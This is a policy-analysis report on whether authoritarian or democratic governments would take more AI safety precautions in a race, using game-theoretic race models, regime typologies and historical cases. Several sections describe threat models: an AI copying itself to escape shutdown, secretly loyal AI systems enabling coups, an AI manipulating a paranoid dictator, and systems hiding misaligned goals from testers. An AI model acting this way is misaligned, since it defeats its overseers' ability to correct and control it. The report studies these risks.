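# Do authoritarian governments take more or fewer safety precautions in an AI race? The arguments and the arms-race record

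## The question and its terms

Companies and governments in several countries, above all the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Many people who study the effort think a badly built system could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about whether an authoritarian government competing to build such systems would take more or fewer safety precautions than a democratic one.

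The argument that authoritarian governments take more safety precautions is that their rulers need to keep power, since many who lose it also lose their freedom or their lives. An AI system that its operators cannot stop threatens that power, so these rulers should fear it and take precautions against it.

The argument that authoritarian governments take fewer safety precautions is that voters cannot remove their rulers for accepting risks that fall on other people. These rulers also hide accidents, so engineers who never hear about them cannot learn from them.

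One safety argument against a democracy slowing down in an AI race depends on the answer. If an authoritarian rival would race ahead carelessly, slowing down leaves the most dangerous work to the less careful side, so it looks like a safety mistake as well as a strategic one. If the rival would be at least as careful, this argument fails, though someone could still want the democracy to win for another reason, such as what each side would do with the technology. Rivalry already affects policy. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists competition with China among the reasons democratic governments dropped much of their earlier language about AI risk, alongside the Trump administration's influence, pressure from industry and the commercial success of AI.

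### Authoritarian governments and their types

A government is authoritarian if its citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. This definition covers many governments that have little else in common. The difference among them that matters most here is who, if anyone, can block the ruler's decisions.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, classify authoritarian regimes largely on that basis. They define a regime as the basic rules, written and unwritten, that determine which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether its members can constrain the dictator. Unwritten rules count because many dictatorships keep democratic-looking institutions for show. They identify 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, and their scheme builds on three types that Geddes proposed in 1999.

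In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments and policy, and no party or army body can check him. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi was one, and Russia under Vladimir Putin is the usual current example.

In a party-based regime, the ruling party's institutions share power with the leader and can constrain him. In the Soviet Union after Stalin, for example, the party's Central Committee removed the country's leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in October 1964. China is the most important current example for this report, but its classification is less certain. Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022, and outsiders cannot easily see how far anyone in the party could still stop him.

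In a military regime the armed forces rule as an institution, and senior officers can restrain or replace the leader. Argentina's junta did so in December 1981, when it replaced Roberto Viola with Leopoldo Galtieri. Myanmar, where the generals took power in a 2021 coup, is a current example. An army officer can also lead a personalist regime, as Qaddafi did. Geddes and colleagues point out that military and personalist regimes may have the same formal institutions but differ in how much the people around the leader can restrain him.

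Governments often mix the types. The QoG data catalogue, which describes the variables in this data set, lists combinations such as party-military and military-personal, as well as monarchies and oligarchies. The same research team later built a measure of personalism and added regime features that change over time, according to the project's page, *Autocratic Regime Data Set*. These additions help with a case like China, where a single label for the whole period since 1949 would put Mao Zedong, the collective leadership of the 2000s and Xi in the same category.

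None of this measures how democratic a country is. Many researchers measure that with Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. Country experts, typically five or more for each item, score things such as media censorship and election violence, and the project combines their scores into indices from 0 to 1. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) then sorts countries into four categories. It uses "autocracy" to mean authoritarian government. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but without enough fairness or freedom of expression and association to give voters a real choice. An electoral democracy meets that standard. A liberal democracy also protects civil liberties and has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

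These are the results for the end of 2025:

| Country | Category | Electoral Democracy Index | Liberal Democracy Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.74 | 0.57 |

China and Russia have similar scores at the bottom of the scale, although China is ruled by a highly organised party and Russia, on most accounts, by one man. A democracy score does not capture that difference, so the Geddes types are needed as well.

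The United States' liberal democracy score fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, which V-Dem's steering committee calls by far the country's largest drop since 1789. The committee gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the new score. Most of the decline came from weaker constraints on the executive, weaker rule of law and less media freedom. Experts score the election items only in election years, so those items still describe the 2024 vote. Because of the drop, Nord and colleagues moved the United States out of the liberal democracy category for the first time in over 50 years, but noted that it might still belong there. In a commentary in the same volume, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary and some of the volume's conclusions overstated.

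The United States is still a democracy under the definition above, because voters can remove its rulers. But checks on the leader also distinguish party-based regimes from personalist ones, and those checks have weakened in the United States, which is usually the democratic example in this comparison.

### What counts as a safety precaution

A safety precaution is a step that lowers the chance of an accident, or of losing control of a technology, but slows the work, adds expense or reduces capability. Examples are delaying the release of an AI model to find out whether its operators can reliably shut it down, and building a second containment wall around a reactor. The definition leaves out measures with no such drawback because every government will take them, so taking them is very little evidence of how careful a government is.

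People often mistake other things for precaution by authoritarian governments, most commonly political control of AI, meaning measures that keep AI output and AI companies obedient to the rulers, whether or not they make the system safer. Suppose a chatbot's makers train it never to criticise the ruling party, and officials test it with thousands of awkward questions before release. The makers then turn it into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own by running programs, sending messages and spending money, and find that they cannot reliably stop it partway through a task. Political control over this system is nearly complete, but there is almost no precaution against the danger that matters here, because the officials' questions did not test whether anyone could switch it off.

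The two can overlap. An office that examines models for forbidden opinions has staff, legal powers and access to the companies, and a government could use all of these to test for dangerous behaviour. But the existence of such an office does not show that the government has done so.

Political control also occurs under democratic governments. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) distinguishes authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, which can occur under any government. It follows six AI systems from conception to use, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China, and finds features that enable such practices in systems from both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. The meaning of "safety" is also confused in American politics. Kraus notes that "AI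 safety" sometimes covers misinformation, diversity and climate change, and that some Republicans now suspect the phrase is a cover for left-wing policy. Disputes over a model's political slant, whichever party starts them, have no bearing on whether its operators can stop the model.

Secrecy against spies is also easy to mistake for a safety precaution. A weapons laboratory might have armed guards, double fences and background checks on every cleaner, but a ventilation system that blows contaminated air back over the workbenches. The guards protect the state from theft but do nothing for the technicians, and they may make matters worse if they also keep out the inspector who would have noticed the filters. Some measures serve both purposes, such as a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, which stops both a thief and a frightened lieutenant from using it. A measure counts as a safety precaution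 if it lowers the chance of an accident or of losing control, whatever else it does.

Having few weapons can also be mistaken for caution. Suppose one country has 100 warheads, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in any year. It should expect 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 accidents a year, or one a decade. Suppose another has 10,000 warheads but handles them so well that the chance for each is 1 in 1,000,000. It should expect 0.01 accidents a year, or one a century, which is a tenth as many as the country with the small arsenal. Having fewer weapons does lower the total risk if the handling stays the same, so a government is taking a precaution if it gives up weapons it wants and can afford in order to have fewer accidents, but not if it could not pay for more or never wanted more.

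### AI race and loss of control

An AI race is a competition in which each side expects a large gain from reaching advanced AI first and a loss from coming second. This expectation discourages precautions because a government that believes it is in a race will see every month of testing as a month lost, even if there is no agreed finishing line or it misjudges how hard the other side is competing. Formal models of the race calculate how much safety each side gives up for speed. The follower is the side that is behind and trying to catch up.

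Democracies also talk openly about racing and about accepting risk to move faster. Kraus recounts that in late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AI that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. NATO, whose members are mostly democracies, explicitly traded precaution for speed in its 2025 plan for adopting new technologies. The plan accepted that "some acquisition and procedural risks need to be an inherent part of innovation". It would therefore be odd to attribute the same choice in Beijing to dictatorship alone.

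Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. If a coding agent deletes a company's database and the engineers restore it from a backup an hour later, the agent has malfunctioned, but the engineers have not lost control of it. They have lost control if the agent copies itself to outside computers and keeps working after they shut down the original, and they cannot find the copies. Loss of control also differs from misuse, in which the system does what its user intends, as when a criminal gets an AI system to help him break into a bank.

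If a general uses an obedient AI system to overthrow an authoritarian ruler, there has been no loss of control in this sense, because the system did what the general told it to do, but the ruler has still lost power. A ruler's fear of losing power therefore covers much more than the fear of AI escaping human control, and he may spend heavily on preventing a coup while doing little to prevent loss of control.

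### What rulers want, what they know and what their organisations carry out

Arguments about authoritarian caution often treat three questions as one: what the rulers want, what they know, and what their organisations carry out. A precaution depends on all three. Suppose a ruler orders a laboratory to stop training a model at the first sign that it is deceiving its testers. The order fails if the testers miss the sign, if they see it but are afraid to report it, or if the laboratory's director receives the report but lets the training run for another week to meet a launch date.

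The argument that authoritarian governments take more precautions rests on what rulers want, which is to stay in office. It is incomplete, because a strong wish to stay in office does not always make people careful. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies in which dictators who feared punishment after losing power were more likely to start wars. The argument that authoritarian governments take fewer precautions combines a claim about what rulers want (they care less about harm to others) with a claim about what they know (they and their engineers do not hear about accidents). Someone who accepted the claim about knowledge but rejected the one about wants would expect an authoritarian government to be careful only about the dangers it had heard of.

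Regime type probably affects each of the three differently. A personalist leader who takes a danger seriously can impose his view quickly because nobody can overrule him. That power also gives his subordinates, who owe him their jobs, a reason to keep bad news to themselves. A party-based regime has more people who can object, but also more people with a shared interest in covering something up. These are guesses to check against cases.

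An accident alone seldom shows which of the three failed. A leak at a weapons plant could mean that the ruler did not care, that nobody had told him the pipes were corroding, or that he had ordered new pipes and the plant manager had spent the money on meeting his quota. Speeches and laws are fairly weak evidence of what rulers want, since rulers have reasons to sound responsible. Whether the equipment was there and whether the staff used it are separate questions, and democracies fail on these too. Sania and colleagues found, among other features of their six systems, human oversight that existed in the rules but failed because the people using the system did not comply.

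## How a race wears down precaution under any government

A government that wants precautions, understands the danger and controls its laboratories may still cut precautions because a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this happens. The paper is about teams of AI developers, but the same reasoning applies if each team is a country. Nothing in the model depends on how a country chooses its rulers, so any loss of safety in it comes from the race alone.

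### The race model

Each team starts with a capability, c, meaning its skill and resources. It then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A team with c = 0.9 and s = 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with c = 0.7 and s = 0.3, which scores 0.4.

The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. In this example the less able team won, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. The losing team's greater care makes no difference because that team never finishes its system.

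A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e = 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it step by step, as one team trims its precautions a little, the others cut theirs in response, and the cycle repeats.

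They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, teams tend to be far apart in skill, and cutting corners seldom changes who wins. When µ is close to 0, cutting corners decides everything, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to take any precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
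|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Higher enmity between teams never makes the race safer, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams also usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

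More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know least about their own and their rivals' capabilities. If a team doesn't know where it stands, a small cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, and the team bears the extra risk in every case where it would have won anyway. If it knows that it is just behind, the same cut may win the race. When teams already know their own capabilities, also knowing their rivals' lowers the risk for two teams at e = 0.5 in the table, but raises it from 33% to 42% at e = 1 and µ = 2.

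### Why the follower sets the limit

The case with two teams and known capabilities most resembles a contest between two countries that watch each other carefully. In it, the leader has a capability advantage of D and chooses safety level s.

If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and 0 otherwise, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and its AI is safe with a probability of almost s − D. Overtaking is the better choice when

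s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore hold at most s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, because the follower would undercut any greater caution. Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression for the leading team's safety when all capabilities are public.

Suppose the leader's skill and its lead of D = 0.2 stay the same. It can be completely safe if e = 0.2. At e = 0.5 its safety level can be at most s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster, and at e = 1 it can be at most 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance.

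Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and mention unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. Their derivation extends easily to that case, though the extension here is not part of the published model. The e in D/e comes from the follower's payoff for losing. The leader's own enmity does not appear, because the leader would always rather win with precautions at D/e than lose to a follower that takes even fewer, whatever its enmity toward that follower.

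The follower's enmity limits how safe the leader can be, whatever form of government either has. If D = 0.2, even a leader with no enmity towards its rival can hold only s = 0.2 when the follower's enmity is 1. With the same D, a leader that dreads its rival's victory as much as a disaster can be completely safe when the follower's enmity is 0.2.

However, D/e is only an upper limit on precautions. A leader that does not care about disasters, or does not believe in them, can take fewer than its lead allows.

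### Where the type of government could enter

Enmity (e) is the most obvious place where the two kinds of government might differ. An authoritarian ruler might expect a democratic rival with far better AI to bring down his regime, which would put his e close to 1. But citizens of a democracy might also think that living under the power of an authoritarian superpower would be about as bad as a disaster. It is not clear which side should have the higher e, and the model does not help answer this.

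Governments could also differ in how much their rulers lose in a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues set every team's payoff from disaster to 0, so they assume that it hurts all teams equally. If a disaster is worth v to the follower instead, the same derivation limits the leader's precaution to D(1 − v)/e. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the limit is 0.4 when v = 0. It rises to 0.8 if the follower's ruler has much more to lose (v = −1) and falls to 0.28 if that ruler expects to sit out the disaster in a bunker (v = 0.3).

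This is a problem for the argument that rulers who fear losing power will be careful, because the same fear may make both a disaster and a rival's victory worse for the ruler. If v falls from 0 to −1 while e rises from 0.5 to 1, the limit is 0.2 × 2/1 = 0.4, the same as before. Fear of losing power makes an authoritarian follower safer only if he fears the AI more than he fears the country he is racing. This calculation does not include his rivals at home.

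Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add type of government to a race model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They suggest that democracies care more about avoiding disasters, by analogy with research finding that democracies take more care to reduce casualties in war. In the model, the race becomes more dangerous as the share of authoritarian governments in it rises, partly because a democracy cuts its own precautions in response to a less careful rival. But the paper assumes this difference and does not test it. If authoritarian rulers cared more about avoiding disasters, races among them would be safer in the same model.

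Small errors in judging the risk also have large effects. In the earlier example, with D = 0.2, e = 0.5 and a leader at s = 0.4, a follower who thinks every chance of disaster is a tenth smaller than it really is puts the leader's chance of success at 46%. It therefore values staying behind at 0.23 and overtaking with s just below 0.2 at about 0.28, so it overtakes. The leader has to lower s to about 0.29 to prevent this. A government that hides accidents from its own engineers could easily misjudge risks by more than a tenth, and so could any government that listens mainly to the companies building the technology.

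### What later models change

In the original model the highest score always wins, which is a strong assumption for unprecedented research. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the side with the lower score some chance of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably a small advantage wins the race. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety is again D/e, and the follower's is (1 − e) times the leader's. At D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the follower chooses 0.2.

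When decisiveness is low, luck matters so much that cutting corners helps little, and both sides stay fairly careful. This suggests that the pressure is weakest early on, when nobody knows which line of research will work, and grows as the race nears its end. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may therefore add to the danger.

They also qualify the finding about information. A side that learns it is far behind may compete less hard, while a side that learns it is close has a strong reason to cut its precautions. In their simulations, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. If the loser also runs dangerous tests during the race, both sides become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the other.

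*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race that unfolds over time. In each period a country can deploy the technology as it stands or wait until it understands it better, though the follower may catch up in the meantime. This changes the prediction about close races, because the effect of a smaller gap depends on the follower. A follower waits if it has little chance of winning or does not much mind losing, so the danger increases if it catches up. But a follower that badly wants to win and has a technology good enough to gamble on may deploy it before it is safe. Such a follower can become more careful once it draws level, because it then has a safer way to compete, so a moderate gap is more dangerous than a tie in this case.

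Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their examples, both countries always deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Just above that figure, the follower can hold back until it catches up. Engineers who reduced the chance from 18% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Reducing it below 16% would make a disaster less likely, since both countries would already be deploying the most powerful version they have.

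In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), simulated developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating an equilibrium. Skipping precautions makes a developer k times as fast but brings a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race for a large prize, all developers would be better off if everyone took precautions when p is above 1 − 1/k, but precaution spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3k). For k = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe development takes over even though it leaves the developers worse off as a group. The paper finds the same result when the setback hits everyone. In a long race, where the gains along the way matter more than the distant prize, safe developers do much better. Believing that the prize is near may therefore reduce precaution as much as having a rival does.

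Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their general willingness to take risks did not by itself explain the pattern. People playing a game are a weak guide to how governments behave, and historical arms races are a better test of whether governments that are behind take more risks.

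### How far can the leader slow down?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down by more than that, he says, Chinese projects that are not slowing down will overtake them. He therefore wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, to give them "breathing room". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes this argument, the essay's central claim about China, in a reply in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Anthropic has also argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it.

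The race model supports part of this, since a larger lead, D, does let the leader take more precautions. But Amodei's limit is the model's worst case. Precautions reduce capability one for one in the model, so slowing down by the length of the lead means s = D, which is the limit only when the follower's e is 1 and it takes no precautions. At e = 0.5, the leader can give up twice its lead because the follower is also taking some precautions. Planning for the worst case may be prudent, but justifying Amodei's rule requires some reason to think that Chinese projects would take no precautions, and whether an authoritarian government would behave that way is the question in dispute.

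How the leader gets its lead also matters. Suppose the United States increases D from 0.2 to 0.3 by cutting off China's access to advanced chips, and China's e rises from 0.4 to 0.8 because its leaders conclude that the United States means to subdue them. The level of safety the United States can maintain falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, even though its lead has grown by half. These numbers are invented, and export controls might have a much smaller effect on Chinese fears. But the fear would have some basis. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that Amodei had earlier called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They think this gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security.

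Qian objects that nobody will say how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, none had a clear answer. She notes that evaluations over the previous year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many Americans still believe China is catching up or about to win. She argues that this is partly because they count advantages that do little for the most advanced models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into computing power, and a slowdown would not change this. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

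In the model, a leader with a real lead of 0.4 over a follower at e = 0.5 could hold s = 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If it mistakenly thinks its lead is only 0.2, it will hold s = 0.4, and the chance rises to 60%. Democracies have misjudged their position this badly before. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and that the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

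Katzke and Futerman object to the race itself, because they argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect the race to go terribly for the winner. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. A rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the project succeeded, losing control of a system that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe for the country that built it, and the sudden jump in capability needed for such an advantage would make control harder. Even a system that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy at home.

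They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the possibility that nobody builds the AI. In their model, some team always does, and the teams choose only how carefully to build it.

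Mutual restraint still depends on what each side expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America does not. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build one. An agreement that reduced the 20% to 5% would change its decision. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so America could raise the 20% by racing.

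*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the fear of coming second makes both players deploy early, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. Katzke and Futerman's illustration has a similar outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing. The prospect of a larger catastrophe does not make either side more cautious if each thinks the other will risk it anyway.

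The disagreement is therefore largely about whether each government could check that the other was keeping its promise. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is hard to reconcile with today's most capable systems, which are commercial products that run in the same kind of data centres as everything else. Inspectors would need to know what a company was training its next model to do, and both Washington and Beijing would find it hard to let the other's inspectors find out.

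## Fear of losing power as a reason for precaution

The race models leave out an authoritarian ruler's rivals at home, who may be more dangerous to him than any foreign country. The argument that he will be careful with AI rests largely on his fear of losing power to them, or to the AI itself. It has four premises:

1. Authoritarian rulers put staying in power above almost everything else.
2. An AI system that escapes control, or that obeys one of the ruler's subordinates instead of him, threatens his power.
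3. Rulers recognise this.
4. The steps they take against it also protect everyone else.

Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024) reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, thinks China has little incentive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He calls the contest to build it a "suicide race" because people are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, an authoritarian government should hold back for its own sake, even without a treaty.

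The argument needs all four premises, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### How much rulers will give up to stay in power

Authoritarian rulers have taken drastic measures to keep power. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that Iran's regime survived the mass protests of January 2026 by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. China's leaders instead gave up a policy they had enforced for nearly three years, sharply easing "zero covid" lockdowns within weeks of nationwide protests in November 2022, though economic strain also played a part.

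But a strong wish to keep power makes a ruler careful only while he feels secure. If he expects to lose power anyway, he has little to lose by gambling, which may explain the link between dictators' fear of punishment and their wars. A ruler who expects a coup next month may put an untested AI system in control of his army because he has no better option.

A leader's interests can also differ from his regime's. An 80-year-old who expects to die in office has much less to lose from a danger 20 years away than his younger colleagues do. This might make a party-based regime more far-sighted than a personalist one. The leader's age matters less if the danger is close, and many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI.

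### Would AI threaten a ruler or protect him?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an algorithm could take over a dictatorship far more easily than a democracy, because a dictatorship's power is concentrated. In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI system that had learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a highly centralised state, it would need to manipulate only one paranoid man. Harari adds that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates, and that an autocrat who gives AI too much power might become its puppet.

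In his book *Nexus*, quoted by Newwz Space, Harari writes that an AI could most easily seize power by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control much of the information that reached him. An AI system in Sejanus's position could read the police reports, warn of plots (some invented) and recommend which generals to arrest, all without needing to break out of a laboratory.

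Harari's argument gives rulers a good reason to fear AI, but it also shows how their fear of other people could make them depend on AI. The less a ruler trusts his ministers, the more he will want a machine to watch them. The argument applies better to personalist regimes than to party-based ones. If an AI system gained control over a party leader, his colleagues might still be able to remove him, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964.

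Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, gives different reasons for rulers to worry. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that AI agents will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Agents can move across borders, change and multiply quickly, and the police can't frighten them into obedience or imprison them. Appeals to loyalty, honour or sacrifice don't move them either, so "machine loyalty" only imitates the human kind. He also expects AI to put many people out of work, which would leave rulers with more angry citizens.

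This is a strong argument that punishment won't work on agents, but a weaker one that regimes can't control them, since people control most machines without threatening them. Engineers can limit an agent's access to money and computers, retrain it or switch it off. Veitch thinks agents will develop in ways that nobody can predict or align with a regime's values, and if so, these methods may fail too. But that is a claim about engineering, and it doesn't follow from agents having no fear of prison.

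Forethought's report makes the main case against the claim that AI threatens rulers. Even dictators now need soldiers to follow their orders, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people might refuse. If AI systems that obey only the ruler could replace them, he would no longer need their consent, and he could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

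Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report, expands on this in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. A leader who wants to seize more power today needs justifications his supporters can rally behind, which limits what he can do. He would not have to justify himself to AI systems that simply followed instructions. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power to a more democratic one because so much of society was dissatisfied. With a sufficiently capable AI workforce, the soldiers might not have needed the rest of society to cooperate.

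For a ruler who fears a coup, this is a reason to want advanced AI sooner. But if he replaced his generals with AI systems, he would have to trust the people who built them. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could have his AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, until armies were using the systems. Davidson thinks 10% of a military's AI systems might be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

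AI that reliably obeys a ruler protects him, but AI that only seems obedient threatens him. If he cares about power, he should be willing to devote resources to finding out which kind he has.

### Do rulers see the danger?

There is some evidence that Chinese officials have heard the warning. After visiting China at the end of May 2023, Elon Musk said he had told senior leaders that a superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. According to the South China Morning Post, he thought the point "resonated" because no government wants a superintelligence to unseat it. This is only Musk's account. Tegmark tells a similar story, which he heard from Musk, about a high-level meeting in early 2023. In his version, the officials reacted strongly, but some "really hadn't thought about that".

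If the story is accurate, senior officials in a government known for guarding its power missed an obvious threat to it until a foreign businessman pointed it out, though they then seem to have understood it quickly. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found mounting evidence that concern about extreme AI risks had spread from China's technical experts to some of its top policy circles. Chinese experts also discuss the danger openly. At a 2026 event with Senator Bernie Sanders, which Pekingnology transcribed, the researcher Zeng Yi agreed that rapid and uncontrolled AI development threatens humanity. Xi's own statements on loss of control are more direct evidence, because experts don't make the decisions.

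A ruler can also believe that AI could escape control without knowing that a particular system might. Forethought notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, meaning its goals visibly differ from theirs. If the system hides its goals, they may use it, succeed, and then lose power to it. A ruler who uses AI to prevent a coup faces the same risk. His fear protects him from obviously misaligned systems, but he needs good tests and honest testers to detect one that hides its goals.

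Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that AI will give rulers better information. They describe a surveillance system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would probably catch all or nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be right. Local officials also adjust their figures to please the leadership, and companies that sell the systems may overstate their reliability. Leaders who see such precise numbers may think they know much more than they do.

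A ruler could make the same mistake about safety. Suppose an AI system passes 99% of its obedience tests, and the company presents this as proof that he can rely on it. He would still know little about whether the system would obey in situations the tests did not cover, such as being ordered to shut itself down during a war. His subordinates might also not tell him about a failed test, and the history of accidents is better evidence on whether they would than any theoretical model.

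### Would the ruler's precautions protect anyone else?

The claim that everyone benefits from a ruler's precautions is strongest for precautions against hidden loyalties. Forethought recommends that auditors look for these loyalties by examining AI models, their training data and the code used to train them. The same work might uncover a dangerous goal that nobody intended. A ruler who feared only a treacherous engineer could therefore fund audits that also made loss of control less likely, which would benefit other countries too.

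But most of the controls that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe in China are meant mainly to regulate what AI systems tell people. Since March 2022, China's internet regulator has required major platforms to register recommendation algorithms that could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization". Later rules for generative AI services added identity checks, content controls and human review of politically sensitive functions.

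An older comment piece, South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, gives an example of this kind of control. Someone asked a chatbot on a Chinese web platform what the Chinese dream was. It answered, "To live in America," and the platform removed the chatbot.

An AI system is correctable if it lets its operators stop, change or retrain it. Whether training it to obey a party makes it correctable depends on what it learns. Rewarding it for approved answers about history teaches it to give those answers, but need not affect how it responds to a shutdown order. Its trainers come closer to making it correctable if they reward it for following the party's orders, including orders to stop. This kind of obedience could make it safer than a system that follows its own judgement.

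One difficulty is deciding who speaks for the party. Suppose AI systems had guarded the Kremlin when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev. They might have arrested the committee if they had learned to obey the party's leader. If they had instead learned to protect the party from traitors, they might have treated anyone who tried to retrain them as a traitor. Forethought describes a similar problem in a democracy, where a military system learns to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance for when the two conflict.

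A system that gives good answers in a test may also behave differently later. Training on political answers could make this worse if it teaches the system to tell officials what they want to hear. These are arguments, not experimental results, so they show only that nobody should assume a politically obedient system is correctable.

A ruler may also take precautions only against dangers that affect him. He has a strong reason to test the AI system that commands his palace guard, but less reason to test one that attacks a foreign country's computers if he expects any accident to stay abroad. Even if he perfectly controlled all his AI systems, his citizens would be safe only from loss of control, and they would have less protection from him.

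### Rivals at home and abroad

Fear of losing power can make a ruler more careful or less careful, depending on whom he fears. If he fears his generals, his ministers or the heads of AI companies, he will want to control who can use the most capable systems and whom those systems obey. This takes time, because inspectors have to check the systems, and the ruler may refuse to let the army use the systems until he trusts them.

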